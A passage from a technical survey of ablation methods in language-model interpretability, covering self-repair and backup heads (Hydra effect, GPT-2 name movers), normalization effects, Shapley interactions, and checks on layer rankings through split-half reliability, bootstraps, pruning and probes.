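| Intact model | 3.0 | 95.3% | 0 |
| Head removed, no compensation | 1.0 | 73.1% | 0.170 |
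| Head removed, later parts restore 1.4 | 2.4 | 91.7% | 0.010 |
| Head removed, later parts restore 2.6 | 3.6 | 97.3% | 0.007 |

In the third row, later components restore 70% of the lost logit difference, but the KL divergence falls by 94%. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits, so a head can rank near the bottom by KL divergence even when later components only partly compensate for its removal. In the last row, they overcompensate, and the model becomes more confident in the correct token. KL divergence alone doesn't distinguish this from incomplete repair.

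The same curvature can make independent heads look redundant. Suppose that two heads each contribute 1 to the logit difference and nothing compensates for their removal. Removing one head gives a KL divergence of 0.031 nats, and removing both gives 0.170, about 2.7 times the sum of the single scores. The interaction is positive in KL even though the heads' effects on the logits are additive. Redundancy tests are therefore easier to interpret in logits.

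### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured compensation in a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They ablated the attention or MLP module of one layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts, replacing its activations at the last position with activations from 15 other prompts (resample ablation).

They measured the logit of the intact model's most likely token, relative to the average logit. In the intact run, they multiplied each module's output by the unembedding to get its direct effect on this logit. They then ablated a module in layer $l$, calculated the direct effects again, and added up the changes in all later modules:

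$$\text{compensation}_l = \sum_{k\ \text{after}\ l} \big(DE_k^{\text{ablated}} - DE_k^{\text{intact}}\big)$$

McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, ablating a module did less damage than the loss of its direct effect alone would do, even though ablation can also disrupt later modules. In their examples, one later attention module increased its contribution while the other attention modules barely changed. They named this the Hydra effect. Late MLPs normally lower the logit of the most likely token, which the paper calls erasure. After the ablation they lowered it less, which also contributed to the recovery.

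The size of the compensation depended on depth:

- Early attention modules had large total effects but almost no direct effect, and the two were poorly correlated.
- In the middle layers, compensation restored about 70% of the lost logit. The relation was most regular at layer 23, where a linear fit between direct effect and compensation explained 92% of the variance.
- The last modules had few later modules that could respond to their removal.

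The 92% measures how predictable the compensation was across prompts, not how much of the logit it restored. At layer 23, where compensation was most predictable, almost all of it came from MLPs erasing less, so other attention modules compensated little.

### Self-repair of single heads

The Hydra study covered one model, whole modules and one kind of prompt. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single heads and ordinary text from the Pile. They tested GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large, Pythia-160M, 410M and 1B, and the larger Llama-7B. They used resample ablation, with a million tokens for most of the models, and defined

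$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE_{\text{head}}$$

The first term is the change in the correct token's logit, and the second is the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda averaged this score for each head over the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. In all seven models, ablating early heads tended to make later components work worse, which gives a negative score, while many heads in later layers had positive scores. They warn against summarizing the result as a fixed percentage for late heads, because heads in the same layer differed widely.

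Scores also varied widely between tokens for the same head. Two heads in Pythia-410M showed self-repair on average, but on some tokens the compensation for removing one of them was larger than its original contribution, so the model did better without it. A third head, L20H14, had substantial direct effects that barely correlated with the damage from removing it. Rushing and Nanda suggest that later components may compensate for this head almost completely.

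Rushing and Nanda traced part of the compensation to individual MLP neurons. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, an effect they call anti-erasure, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. The formula counts the other $0.7x$ as self-repair, although no other component has taken over the head's function.

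When a late head in Pythia-160M was ablated, the neuron in the last MLP that compensated most was usually one that had been lowering the correct token's logit and now lowered it less. The neurons involved varied with the text, and no single neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens with the most self-repair.

### The share due to final normalization

Even heads in the last layer of Pythia showed self-repair, although its parallel design leaves nothing after them except the final normalization and the unembedding. Let $S$ be the factor by which the normalization divides the intact stream, and $S'$ the factor after the ablation. For a last-layer head, Rushing and Nanda derive

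$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE_{\text{head}}$$

Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so $S/S'$ is greater than 1 and the normalization amplifies everything that remains. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 1, the replacement contributes nothing, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 1 = −0.72, whereas it would fall by 1 if the normalization scale stayed fixed. The change in scale accounts for the 0.28 difference, and no other component has responded.

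How often this happens depends on the replacement. For one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, the ratio was above 1 for 90.7% of tokens with resampling, 98.8% with means and 100% with zeros. Zeroing another head in that layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head's own contribution to that logit had been positive.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization contributes about 30%, but they give this figure both as a share of the head's direct effect and as a share of self-repair. These are different quantities. If later components restore 60% of a direct effect, for example, 30% of the direct effect is half of the self-repair. They also limit each token's share to between 0% and 100% so that a few extreme values don't dominate the average. They present the result as a sign that normalization matters, not as a precise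 measurement.

Normalization can change the whole distribution less than it changes one logit, because it rescales all logits together. In the example, if a rival token has a logit of 12, a ratio of 1.02 adds 0.30 to the correct token's logit and 0.24 to the rival's, so the difference between them grows by only 0.06. An estimate based on the correct token's logit therefore doesn't show how much normalization reduces the KL divergence.

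### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

The best-documented case of self-repair is in GPT-2 Small's indirect object task. Three "name mover" heads copy the correct name to the output. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three, and the logit difference between the names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The combined direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

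Gong and colleagues tested whether the backups' response helps preserve the prediction by removing the name movers and holding the eight backups at their outputs from the intact run. The logit difference fell to about 1.72, which is 0.57 lower than when the backups could respond. The response therefore helps, but two-thirds of the original difference remained without it. Weaker copy suppression by heads such as L10H7 may be part of the reason.

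Gong and colleagues also tested how well different scores find the backups among the 141 heads that are not name movers. Their own method, conditional co-ablation, measures how much a head's effect grows after the removal of a chosen set $S$:

$$\text{growth}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u)$$

Here $\delta z_u$ is the change in the logits from removing head $u$ in the intact model, and $\delta z_{u|S}$ is the change from removing it when $S$ is already removed. $\mathcal{E}$ is the average of $\delta z^{\top} F\,\delta z$, where $F$ is the Fisher matrix of the intact model's output. If the effects of $u$ and $S$ on the logits are additive, the two changes are equal and the score is zero. The method therefore doesn't falsely indicate redundancy in the two-head example.

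The table gives the probability that each score ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head. Chance is 0.5.

| Score | Probability |
|---|---|
| Single ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Ablation effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in the ablation effect | 0.941 |
| Growth, with normalization factors held fixed | 0.983 |

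Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone was only slightly better than chance at finding the backups. The growth score also depended on which heads Gong and colleagues removed first. When they instead removed other sets of three heads, matched to the name movers for depth, damage and effect on the output, the probability fell to 0.40.

The evidence from other kinds of heads is weaker. In 12 further tests, Gong and colleagues measured repair directly by holding each head at its intact output, then compared the results with the growth score. The rank correlation was positive in 11 tests but averaged only 0.123, so a high growth score does not reliably indicate repair in every circuit.

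### Learned mechanism or by-product

The researchers who first described backup heads suggested that the model learned to compensate because it was trained with dropout. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary, though it may still encourage self-repair in models that use it. They speculate that training sometimes breaks components by accident, which would make robustness useful, but they have no direct evidence for this.

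Rushing and Nanda raise the possibility that much of self-repair may be a side effect of ablations that put the model in states that did not occur in training. They also discuss the iterative inference hypothesis, that each layer reduces the remaining error in a provisional prediction. Under this hypothesis, if one head fails to move a name, the information that the name still needs moving stays in the residual stream. A later head can respond to that information, so self-repair requires no special mechanism for handling damage.

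Some of their observations fit this hypothesis. The backup heads also move names on ordinary text when the name movers are intact. In GPT-2 Medium, adding one head's output back to its own input reduced its direct effect, as if the head detected that its output was already present. But heads that attend to the previous token and heads that continue repeated sequences did not seem to have backups, so the hypothesis can't describe every head.

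Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested whether compensation begins only after a component fails. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried over half of the signal that separated the answers. Ahmad and colleagues varied that signal from its normal strength ($\lambda = 1$) through zero ($\lambda = 0$) to its reverse ($\lambda = -1$), and measured the contribution of later components:

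$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A straight line with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ means that the component already responds to the signal in the intact model and that its contribution rises steadily as the signal weakens. If the component switched on only after a failure, its contribution would stay flat and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines at three strengths and used them to predict the contributions at two intermediate ones. The predictions explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. Of 81 later neurons and directions, 52 had clearly negative slopes and 16 had clearly positive ones. In GPT-2 Small's indirect object task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect fitted the law, all with negative slopes.

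Ahmad and colleagues conclude that an ablation releases an opposition that was already present. The test supports a gradual response, but other smooth curves could also pass through intermediate points. The researchers chose components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the 52 negative slopes are weak evidence of how common such components are. Three of the ten heads in GPT-2 Small remain unexplained.

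Gong and colleagues also report figures that suggest a gradual response, although they describe the backups as "dormant". The backups already contributed 0.57 to the logit difference before any ablation, and their contribution grew as more name movers were removed.

Normalization plays a limited role in these cases, according to the newer work. Ahmad and colleagues attribute to it at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. When Gong and colleagues held the normalization factors fixed, the backups kept about 80% of their growth. Compensation also seems to depend on what the missing component computed, not only on the size of the disturbance. Gong and colleagues' results with matched sets of heads support this, and *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports a similar result for a vision model. For heads in Pythia's last layer, however, normalization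 is the only possible source of self-repair.

The rest of the compensation comes from learned weights, but these studies don't show that the weights developed to protect the model from damage. Copy suppression lowers the loss on ordinary text, which is enough to explain why a model learns it, and self-repair is a side effect. It is less clear why a model would learn several heads that can move the same name.

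### Restoring one of two residual streams

A researcher can also remove two components and then restore one of them. Peng and colleagues did this for every pair of streams in their four-stream model. The table gives the share of the joint KL divergence that each restoration removed, averaged over layers:

| Streams set to zero | Recovery after restoring the first | Recovery after restoring the second | Difference (points) |
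|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 84.4% | 58.7% | 25.7 |
| 0 and 2 | 80.6% | 74.8% | 5.8 |
| 0 and 3 | 71.1% | 66.5% | 4.7 |
| 1 and 2 | 58.5% | 81.1% | 22.6 |
| 1 and 3 | 66.6% | 82.4% | 15.9 |
| 2 and 3 | 72.8% | 71.5% | 1.3 |

Restoring stream 1 always recovers less than restoring the other stream in the pair, so the model seems to depend on stream 1 least. Peng and colleagues single out streams 1 and 3 as an unequal pair, but stream 1 differs even more from streams 0 and 2.

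They interpret the high recovery from either stream 0 or stream 2 as redundancy, but components that aren't redundant can also produce high recovery. In the two-head example, restoring one of the independent heads lowers the KL divergence from 0.170 to 0.031 nats, a recovery of 82%, although neither head can perform the other's function.

A rough calculation allows a better test. If the streams' effects on the logits are small, add up and point in the same direction, the divergences are proportional to $a_i^2$, $a_j^2$ and $(a_i+a_j)^2$, where $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the sizes of the effects. The two recovery figures, $R_i$ and $R_j$, must then satisfy

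$$\sqrt{1-R_i} + \sqrt{1-R_j} = 1$$

Complete redundancy would give a sum of 0. The sums for the six pairs lie between 0.94 and 1.12, so the table looks much like what additive effects would produce. The approximation is crude here, since zeroing two streams can cause a large divergence and the figures are averages over layers. Repeating the experiment with changes in logits would test redundancy more clearly.

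### Removing heads in order of synergy

*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* removes heads cumulatively to test whether those that process information jointly matter more than others. Two sources are redundant if they carry the same information, and synergistic if some information is available only from both together. For example, neither of two coin tosses alone gives any information about whether they match.

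The paper records the size of each head's output while a model generates 100 tokens, which gives one time series per head. For every pair of heads, it estimates how much synergy and redundancy persist from one token to the next. It averages these values for each head, ranks the heads on both, and subtracts the redundancy rank from the synergy rank. Heads in the middle layers are the most synergistic by this measure. In Pythia-1B, this pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually.

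The ablation test removes attention heads in models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, and expert modules in DeepSeek V2 Lite. In all four models, removing the most synergistic components first produced a larger KL divergence than removing the same number in random order (averaged over five orders).

The result shows that removing the most synergistic heads first is damaging, but synergy may not be the reason. These heads are concentrated in the middle layers, so removing them first takes out much of the attention in neighbouring layers, while a random order spreads the losses across the network. Many removals at once may damage the middle layers even where a single removal does little. A random order that removed as many heads from each layer as the synergy order does would separate the effect of synergy from that of depth. The KL test also doesn't include removing the most redundant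 heads first, and the paper doesn't state what replaces a removed head's output.

A second experiment, which did include redundant heads, added noise to the weights of the most synergistic 25% of heads, the most redundant 25%, or a random selection, and measured accuracy on mathematics problems. Accuracy fell most with noise in the synergistic heads and least with noise in the redundant heads. This result supports the ranking, though the experiment has the same problem with depth.

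Synergy in this paper refers to statistical patterns in the sizes of the heads' outputs. Two heads can have such a pattern without either affecting what the other contributes to the prediction, so synergy also differs from an interaction between ablations.

### Interaction terms and Shapley values

In a cumulative removal, the damage attributed to each component depends on which ones are already missing. If either of two heads is enough, the first removal costs nothing and the second costs $D$. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, removes this dependence by averaging a component's added damage over all possible orders. For $n$ components forming the set $N$, it is

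$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Shapley values add up to the damage from removing all the components, but single ablation scores generally don't. In the interchangeable pair from the first table, each component gets $D/2$, the average of 0 when it is removed first and $D$ when it is removed second. In the jointly needed pair, each also gets $D/2$, because the first removal does damage $D$ and the second adds none. The Shapley value therefore corrects the ranking but doesn't show whether two components can replace each other or are both needed.

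Interaction terms keep that information. The term for a set $T$ is the part of its joint effect that smaller sets don't explain:

$$I_T = \sum_{A \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|A|}\, v(A)$$

For two components, this is the interaction in the first table, which is $+D$ for the interchangeable pair and $-D$ for the jointly needed pair. In the Shapley value, each term $I_T$ is split equally among the members of $T$, so $\phi_i$ is the sum of $I_T/|T|$ over all sets $T$ that contain $i$.

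The difficulty is the number of sets. For GPT-2 Small, a complete calculation on one batch of text needs these numbers of runs:

| Components | Single removals | Pairs | All possible sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers | 12 | 66 | 4,096 |
| 24 modules | 24 | 276 | 16.8 million |
| 144 heads | 144 | 10,296 | 2.2 × 10⁴³ |

Exact Shapley values can therefore be computed for GPT-2 Small's layers but not for its heads. Researchers can estimate the values for heads by removing them in many random orders and averaging the damage each one adds. With 144 heads, 1,000 orders take 144,000 runs. *Neuron Shapley*, a 2020 method that Gong and colleagues mention, applies this kind of averaging over many combinations to single neurons.

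Conditional co-ablation takes fewer evaluations because it considers only one set of missing heads. When that set is the three name movers, scoring the other 141 heads takes 284 evaluations. The change in each head's effect includes its interactions with every combination of the three name movers, but doesn't separate those interactions.

Shapley values also give a lot of weight to badly damaged models, because on average half of the other components are already missing when a component is removed. This is a particular problem for layers, because removing the first layer is catastrophic. The first layer is removed before any given later layer in half of all orders, so half of the weight in the later layer's Shapley value falls on models that have already lost the first layer.

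## Checking layer rankings against repeat runs, pruning and internal measurements

A layer ranking comes from a limited sample of text and usually from one trained model, so a different sample or model could change the order. Researchers can check the ranking by repeating the ablations with other samples or models, deleting the low-ranked layers together, or comparing the ranking with measurements that leave the model unchanged.

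### Split-half correlation

To test how much a ranking depends on the prompts, a researcher splits them at random into two halves, averages each layer's scores on each half, and correlates the two sets of averages. Repeating this with many random splits makes the result depend less on any one split. Spearman's rank correlation suits layers better than Pearson's because removing the first layer does so much damage that this one point can push the Pearson correlation close to 1, even if the other layers are in random order.

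Each half contains only half the data, so the correlation understates the reliability of the full ranking. If $r$ is the correlation between the halves, researchers can estimate the reliability $R$ of the full ranking with the Spearman-Brown formula:

$$R = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

A split-half correlation of 0.6, for example, implies a reliability of 0.75. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) uses this formula to test how consistently irrelevant text in a prompt changes a model's accuracy on particular questions. The paper's average split-half correlations ranged from 0.73 on one benchmark to 0.50 on another. It also calculates how far noise lowers the correlation between two measurements with reliabilities $R_1$ and $R_2$:

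$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

The same calculation applies to layer scores, though only approximately to ranks. Suppose the scores on news and on computer code each have a reliability of 0.75, and the true correlation between them is 0.9. The observed correlation would be about 0.68. A researcher might conclude that the model uses different layers for code, even though noise accounts for most of the disagreement.

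A highly reliable ranking can still be wrong. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) split its prompts in half ten times and compared the 100 highest-scoring connections from each half. In Gemma-3-12B, the two halves gave similar connections on open-ended judgement tasks, but those connections reproduced almost none of the model's behaviour. The paper therefore treats the overlap only as a check that the scores are stable. Similarly, if zero ablation exaggerates a layer's importance, it will do so in both halves.

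### Bootstrap intervals

A bootstrap shows which differences between layers are larger than the noise. The researcher draws a new sample of the same size from the original texts, with replacement, so some texts appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher then recalculates every layer's score and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results gives an interval for a layer's score, its rank, or the difference between two layers' scores. The interval for the difference is often the most informative, because ablating either layer often does great damage on the same texts, and this shared variation cancels out.

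Suppose removing layer 5 gives a KL divergence 0.02 nats higher on average than removing layer 6, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.10 nats across texts. With 100 texts, the 95% confidence interval for the mean difference runs from about 0.00 to 0.04, which is just enough to rank layer 5 above layer 6. With ten texts, the number Wietrzykowski used, it runs from about −0.04 to 0.08, so the order is uncertain.

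The researcher should resample whole texts, since tokens from the same text are not independent. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) does something similar for Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model. Five prompts share each passage, so the bootstrap resamples the 200 passages instead of the individual prompts.

Resampling texts doesn't show how much the results depend on other choices, such as which donor prompts are used. Mazaheri copied activations from donor prompts into other prompts and tested 42 components, including attention heads and whole modules. With four different assignments of donors, 21, 19, 15 and 23 components had significant effects, but only 14 were significant in all four. Of the 12 components whose status changed, ten were individual heads with very small effects. The results for whole modules and the residual stream were stable. When resample ablation is used to rank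 heads, it is therefore worth repeating with new donor assignments.

Checking a ranking matters more when the scores are close. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* reports a KL divergence of 0.0021 nats for the highest-scoring head and a median of 0.0014. An error of a few ten-thousandths of a nat could reorder several of the 12 heads. Rankings can also be tested by changing the values that replace the ablated activations. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, zero and mean ablation of groups of components produced accuracy drops that correlated at 0.90 to 0.97, although rankings of single components can agree much less.

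### New seeds, tasks and further training

A model trained again from a new random seed may use different components even if it performs equally well. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained four tiny models, each with two layers and one head per layer, to match a verb to its subject in artificial sentences. All four were at least 99.2% accurate. Masking second-layer attention from the verb's position to the subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of them, but not in the fourth.

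Repeat runs also provide a baseline for judging differences between domains. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) trained probes on two 8-billion-parameter models to predict whether an answer was correct. Each probe learned a weight for every layer. These weights varied more between random seeds than between languages, so their average rank correlation of 0.69 across languages may not mean that different layers matter for different languages.

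In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) tested whether further training changes which layers matter. They compared four versions each of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B: the base model and versions trained by instruction tuning, by imitating a stronger model, and by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They removed one layer at a time from each version and measured accuracy on 1,000 GSM8K problems, 500 harder problems from MATH500, and 1,000 factual questions from TriviaQA.

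Layer 23 in Qwen and layers 15 and 18 in Llama stood out both before and after the further training. Removing one of these layers lowered accuracy on mathematics by 60% to 80%. On TriviaQA, the largest drops were 10% to 30%, and no layer was critical except the first ones, whose removal left the models unable to write coherent text. A layer's importance for mathematics therefore doesn't predict its importance for recalling facts.

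With 1,000 questions and an accuracy near 50%, the 95% interval is about 3 percentage points either way. Noise can't explain the critical layers, but it could change the order of many others. The versions also share their pretraining, so their agreement doesn't show that a model pretrained from another seed would have the same critical layers.

Models of different sizes have different numbers of layers, so their layers are usually compared by relative depth. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, found a broadly similar pattern in seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. The residual stream changed direction least across the deeper layers and a great deal at the last layer. Phi-2, the smallest of the seven, was an exception because its last few layers all seemed important, so the pattern may not hold in even smaller models.

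Few ablation studies report how stable their rankings are. Of six from 2025 and 2026, only Mazaheri's gives bootstrap intervals in its main text, and none gives a split-half correlation. The other five are by Nepal and colleagues, Gromov and colleagues, Sharma and colleagues, Javadov (*When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, 2026), and Jo, Ko and colleagues (*Task-aware Block Pruning with Output Distribution Signals for Large Language Models*, 2026). Sharma and colleagues do report the spread around their average effects.

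### Deleting the lowest-ranked layers together

Pruning, which makes a model smaller by deleting parts of it, is a practical test of a layer ranking. The lowest-ranked layers may not be the best group to delete, because redundancy and self-repair can make one layer more important after another is deleted. They would be the best group if the effects of single removals were independent.

Jo and colleagues compare several ways of choosing layers to delete from two models with 32 layers each, without any retraining. One existing method removes each layer in turn, ranks the layers by the rise in perplexity, and deletes the lowest-ranked ones together. Another repeats the ranking after each deletion. The table gives average accuracy on seven multiple-choice benchmarks, where both intact models scored about 76.5%:

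| Basis for choosing layers | Llama-3-8B, 4 deleted | Llama-3-8B, 8 deleted | Mistral-7B, 4 deleted | Mistral-7B, 8 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, ranked once | 65.3% | 56.6% | 63.0% | 53.2% |
| Perplexity, ranked again after each deletion | 69.3% | 56.6% | 70.0% | 62.0% |
| Change in the entropy of hidden activations | 51.1% | 47.5% | 44.9% | 44.4% |
| Change in intermediate predictions | 70.5% | 60.9% | 71.6% | 63.6% |

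Ranking the layers again raised Mistral's accuracy by 7.0 points after four deletions and 8.8 points after eight. A ranking from single removals was therefore unreliable for choosing which layers to delete together in this model. In Llama-3-8B, the two methods differed by four points after four deletions but gave almost identical results on every benchmark after eight. They had probably deleted nearly the same layers by then.

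#### Retraining after deletion

Gromov and colleagues instead look for a block of neighbouring layers across which the residual stream changes direction least. They measure the angular distance between the stream at the start of the block and the stream at the end:

$$d = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{x_l \cdot x_{l+n}}{\lVert x_l\rVert\,\lVert x_{l+n}\rVert}\right)$$

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 0.5 if they are perpendicular. The measurement uses only the last token of each text. After deleting the block with the smallest distance, the researchers trained the remaining layers briefly on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text, a step they call healing.

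Accuracy on MMLU stayed fairly flat at first, then collapsed to chance after about 20% of layers were deleted in the Qwen models, 25% in Phi-2, 35% in Mistral-7B and 45% to 55% in the Llama-2 models. Healing delayed the collapse only slightly, but it had a much larger effect on next-token prediction. Without healing, the loss rose sharply to the level of random guessing at about the point where MMLU accuracy collapsed, whereas with healing it rose slowly and steadily, even past that point.

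Gromov and colleagues also tried deleting the deepest layers except the last one, without measuring any distances. In Llama-2-70B, this did badly before healing (retraining after the deletion), even when few layers were deleted. After healing, it performed about as well as choosing layers by distance. They conclude that healing mainly repairs the mismatch between the layers on either side of the gap. Success after retraining is therefore weak evidence for a layer ranking, because the remaining layers can adapt to the deletion and a poor choice of layers may look as good as a better one. Pruning without retraining is a closer test of what the original model relied on.

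#### Small models trained without upper attention

Kumar and Srinivasan (2025), in *SHISHULM*, asked whether models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters need attention in their upper layers at all. They trained new models from scratch with attention in only the lower two-thirds of the original layers. The upper layers kept their MLPs, and a few extra MLPs restored the original number of parameters. After training on 50 billion tokens, validation perplexity was almost unchanged:

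| Model size | Attention in every layer | MLP-only upper layers |
|---|---|---|
| 125M | 14.55 | 14.44 |
| 350M | 12.49 | 12.60 |
| 600M | 11.70 | 11.65 |
| 1B | 11.03 | 11.03 |
| 1.5B | 10.67 | 10.54 |

The largest difference is equivalent to only 0.012 nats of loss. Results became clearly worse when Kumar and Srinivasan kept attention in fewer than about half of the layers, or when they removed attention without adding MLPs.

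A small model can therefore learn to predict text well without attention in its upper third. An existing model, such as GPT-2 Small, may still use its upper attention modules. The new models could learn during training to do the necessary computation in other parts of the network, whereas an ablated model runs with weights that were trained with those modules in place.

### Why loss and task accuracy select different layers

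Loss depends on the probability of the correct token across the whole vocabulary, while accuracy on a multiple-choice test usually depends only on which option scores highest. Suppose the correct option has a probability of 0.04 and its closest rival 0.02. If removing layer A divides both by ten, the loss at that position rises by 2.3 nats, but the model still chooses correctly. If removing layer B lowers the correct option from 0.30 to 0.28 and raises a rival from 0.28 to 0.30, the loss rises by only 0.07 nats, but the answer is now wrong. Layer A would therefore rank above layer B by loss but below it by accuracy.

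A task may also depend on a small share of tokens. A layer that handles arithmetic could matter a lot for the tokens that contain calculations and still have little effect on average loss over web text. In Nepal and colleagues' experiment, Qwen without layer 23 still wrote fluent solutions. In one example it set up the calculation correctly but gave 120 divided by 0.4 as 2,400 instead of 300.

Errors of this kind accumulate in long solutions. If a solution has 20 steps, each with a 95% chance of being right, and any mistake ruins the answer, about 36% of answers will be correct. The contrast between mathematics and TriviaQA may partly reflect how many steps the model must get right. But length alone doesn't explain Gromov and colleagues' results. In Llama-2-70B, any amount of pruning reduced accuracy on GSM8K and also on HellaSwag, which doesn't require a written solution. Accuracy on MMLU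 held up at first, even when the model had to write out its reasoning. Gromov and colleagues suggest that deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for recalling knowledge.

Jo and colleagues argue that the choice of layers to delete should depend on the task. They use a version of the logit lens to measure how predictions for multiple-choice answers change from one layer to the next. Deleting the layers with the lowest scores on this measure gave the best average accuracy in the table. However, they report the best-performing version of their method for each model, which favours it in the comparison.

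The average can also hide opposite effects on different tests. With eight layers deleted from Llama-3-8B, their method scored 64.3% on BoolQ, a yes/no test, against 42.1% for the repeated perplexity ranking, but it did worse on ARC-Easy (53.8% against 61.8%). Kumar and Srinivasan's results suggest why BoolQ scores can vary so much. Their ordinary 125-million-parameter model scored 37.6%, and the version without upper attention scored 62.1%. These figures add up to almost 100%, as they would if one model nearly always answered "yes" and the other "no". A change in the default answer can therefore change accuracy a lot even if reading ability stays the same.

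### Activation size and routing weight

Measurements that don't alter the model take less compute than ablations, since one run can cover every layer, but they can be misleading. A layer may write a small vector that later layers depend on, or a large one that they barely use, as Timkey and van Schijndel found for the largest dimensions of GPT-2's residual stream. In Jo and colleagues' comparison, choosing layers by the change in entropy of their hidden activations gave much lower accuracy than choosing them by ablation.

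Javadov tested whether routing weights, which control how much each part of a model reads from different sources, predict causal effects. The main model has 600 million parameters and 28 layers. Each attention or MLP module reads a weighted average of its sources instead of an equally weighted sum of all earlier outputs. The four kinds of source are the embedding, the latest completed block of layers, older blocks, and the block in progress. The model learns the weights during training, and researchers can inspect them directly.

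The task was to find the value that belonged to a given key in a short list, with 200 prompts and four possible answers. To ablate a source, Javadov set its weight to zero and scaled up the others so that they again summed to one. The table compares the original weights with the rise in loss on the correct answer:

| Source | Weight in attention | Loss rise, attention | Weight in MLPs | Loss rise, MLPs |
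|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.195 | 0.130 | 0.228 | 6.382 |
| Latest completed block | 0.099 | 0.016 | 0.085 | 0.064 |
| Older blocks | 0.368 | 1.885 | 0.083 | −0.193 |
| Block in progress | 0.338 | 2.444 | 0.603 | 1.254 |

The source with the greatest weight did not have the greatest effect in either kind of module. In the MLPs, the embedding had less than half the weight of the block in progress but five times its effect. Nearly all of the embedding's effect was in the first third of the network. The latest completed block received 8.5% to 9.9% of the weight but had no detectable effect.

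The weights were still somewhat informative. Across all eight combinations in the table, weight and effect have a rank correlation of about 0.74, mainly because several sources are low on both. Part of the disagreement may also arise because the weights are averages at the final token of correctly answered prompts, while the ablation scores cover all 200 prompts and the ablations seem to apply at every position.

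Javadov avoided most of these complications in a control experiment that loaded an ordinary model into the same framework with fixed routing weights. Attention and MLP modules both gave a weight of 0.840 to the block in progress, but ablating this source raised the loss by 2.6 in attention and 8.8 in the MLPs.

### Probes and intermediate readouts

A probe can find information that the model doesn't need for its answer. In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues trained their tiny models to close nested brackets in the right order. On the harder versions of the task, a probe's estimates of nesting depth from the residual stream had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth, but deleting the directions the probe used did not lower the model's accuracy. Masking attention to the bracket that had to be closed next lowered accuracy by 96.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for masking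 a random connection.

Mazaheri found something similar when Qwen3.6-27B answered questions about passages in 20 languages. A single linear probe identified the language in 57.5% of cases even when the question was whether the passage contained a question mark, which doesn't require knowing the language. The same probe with shuffled labels scored at most 9.0%.

Mazaheri also compared intermediate readouts with changes in the model's answer. The readout resembles the logit lens, but first applies an average linear estimate of what the later layers do. The model had to give the symbol assigned to a passage's language. Mazaheri copied in activations from a prompt in another language, using either the residual stream after layer 39, the whole attention output at that layer, or the output of one head.

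All three replacements moved the readout towards the new language by similar amounts, between 1.63 and 1.83 powers of ten in the language's rank among all tokens. Their effects on the answer differed by a factor of 7.4. Copying the stream made the model switch to the new language's symbol in 29 of 80 cases, copying the attention output did so in one, and copying the single head's output did so in none. On this logarithmic scale, the gap between 1.63 and 1.83 is a factor of 1.6 in rank, which is far too small to account for the difference in answers.

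The scale of a readout can also change which layer seems most important. The language was most visible at layer 26 when measured by its percentile among all tokens, but at layer 41 when measured by the logarithm of its rank. In a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, ranks 1 and 25 have almost the same percentile, so the percentile misses much of the improvement in the later layers.

### When disagreement matters

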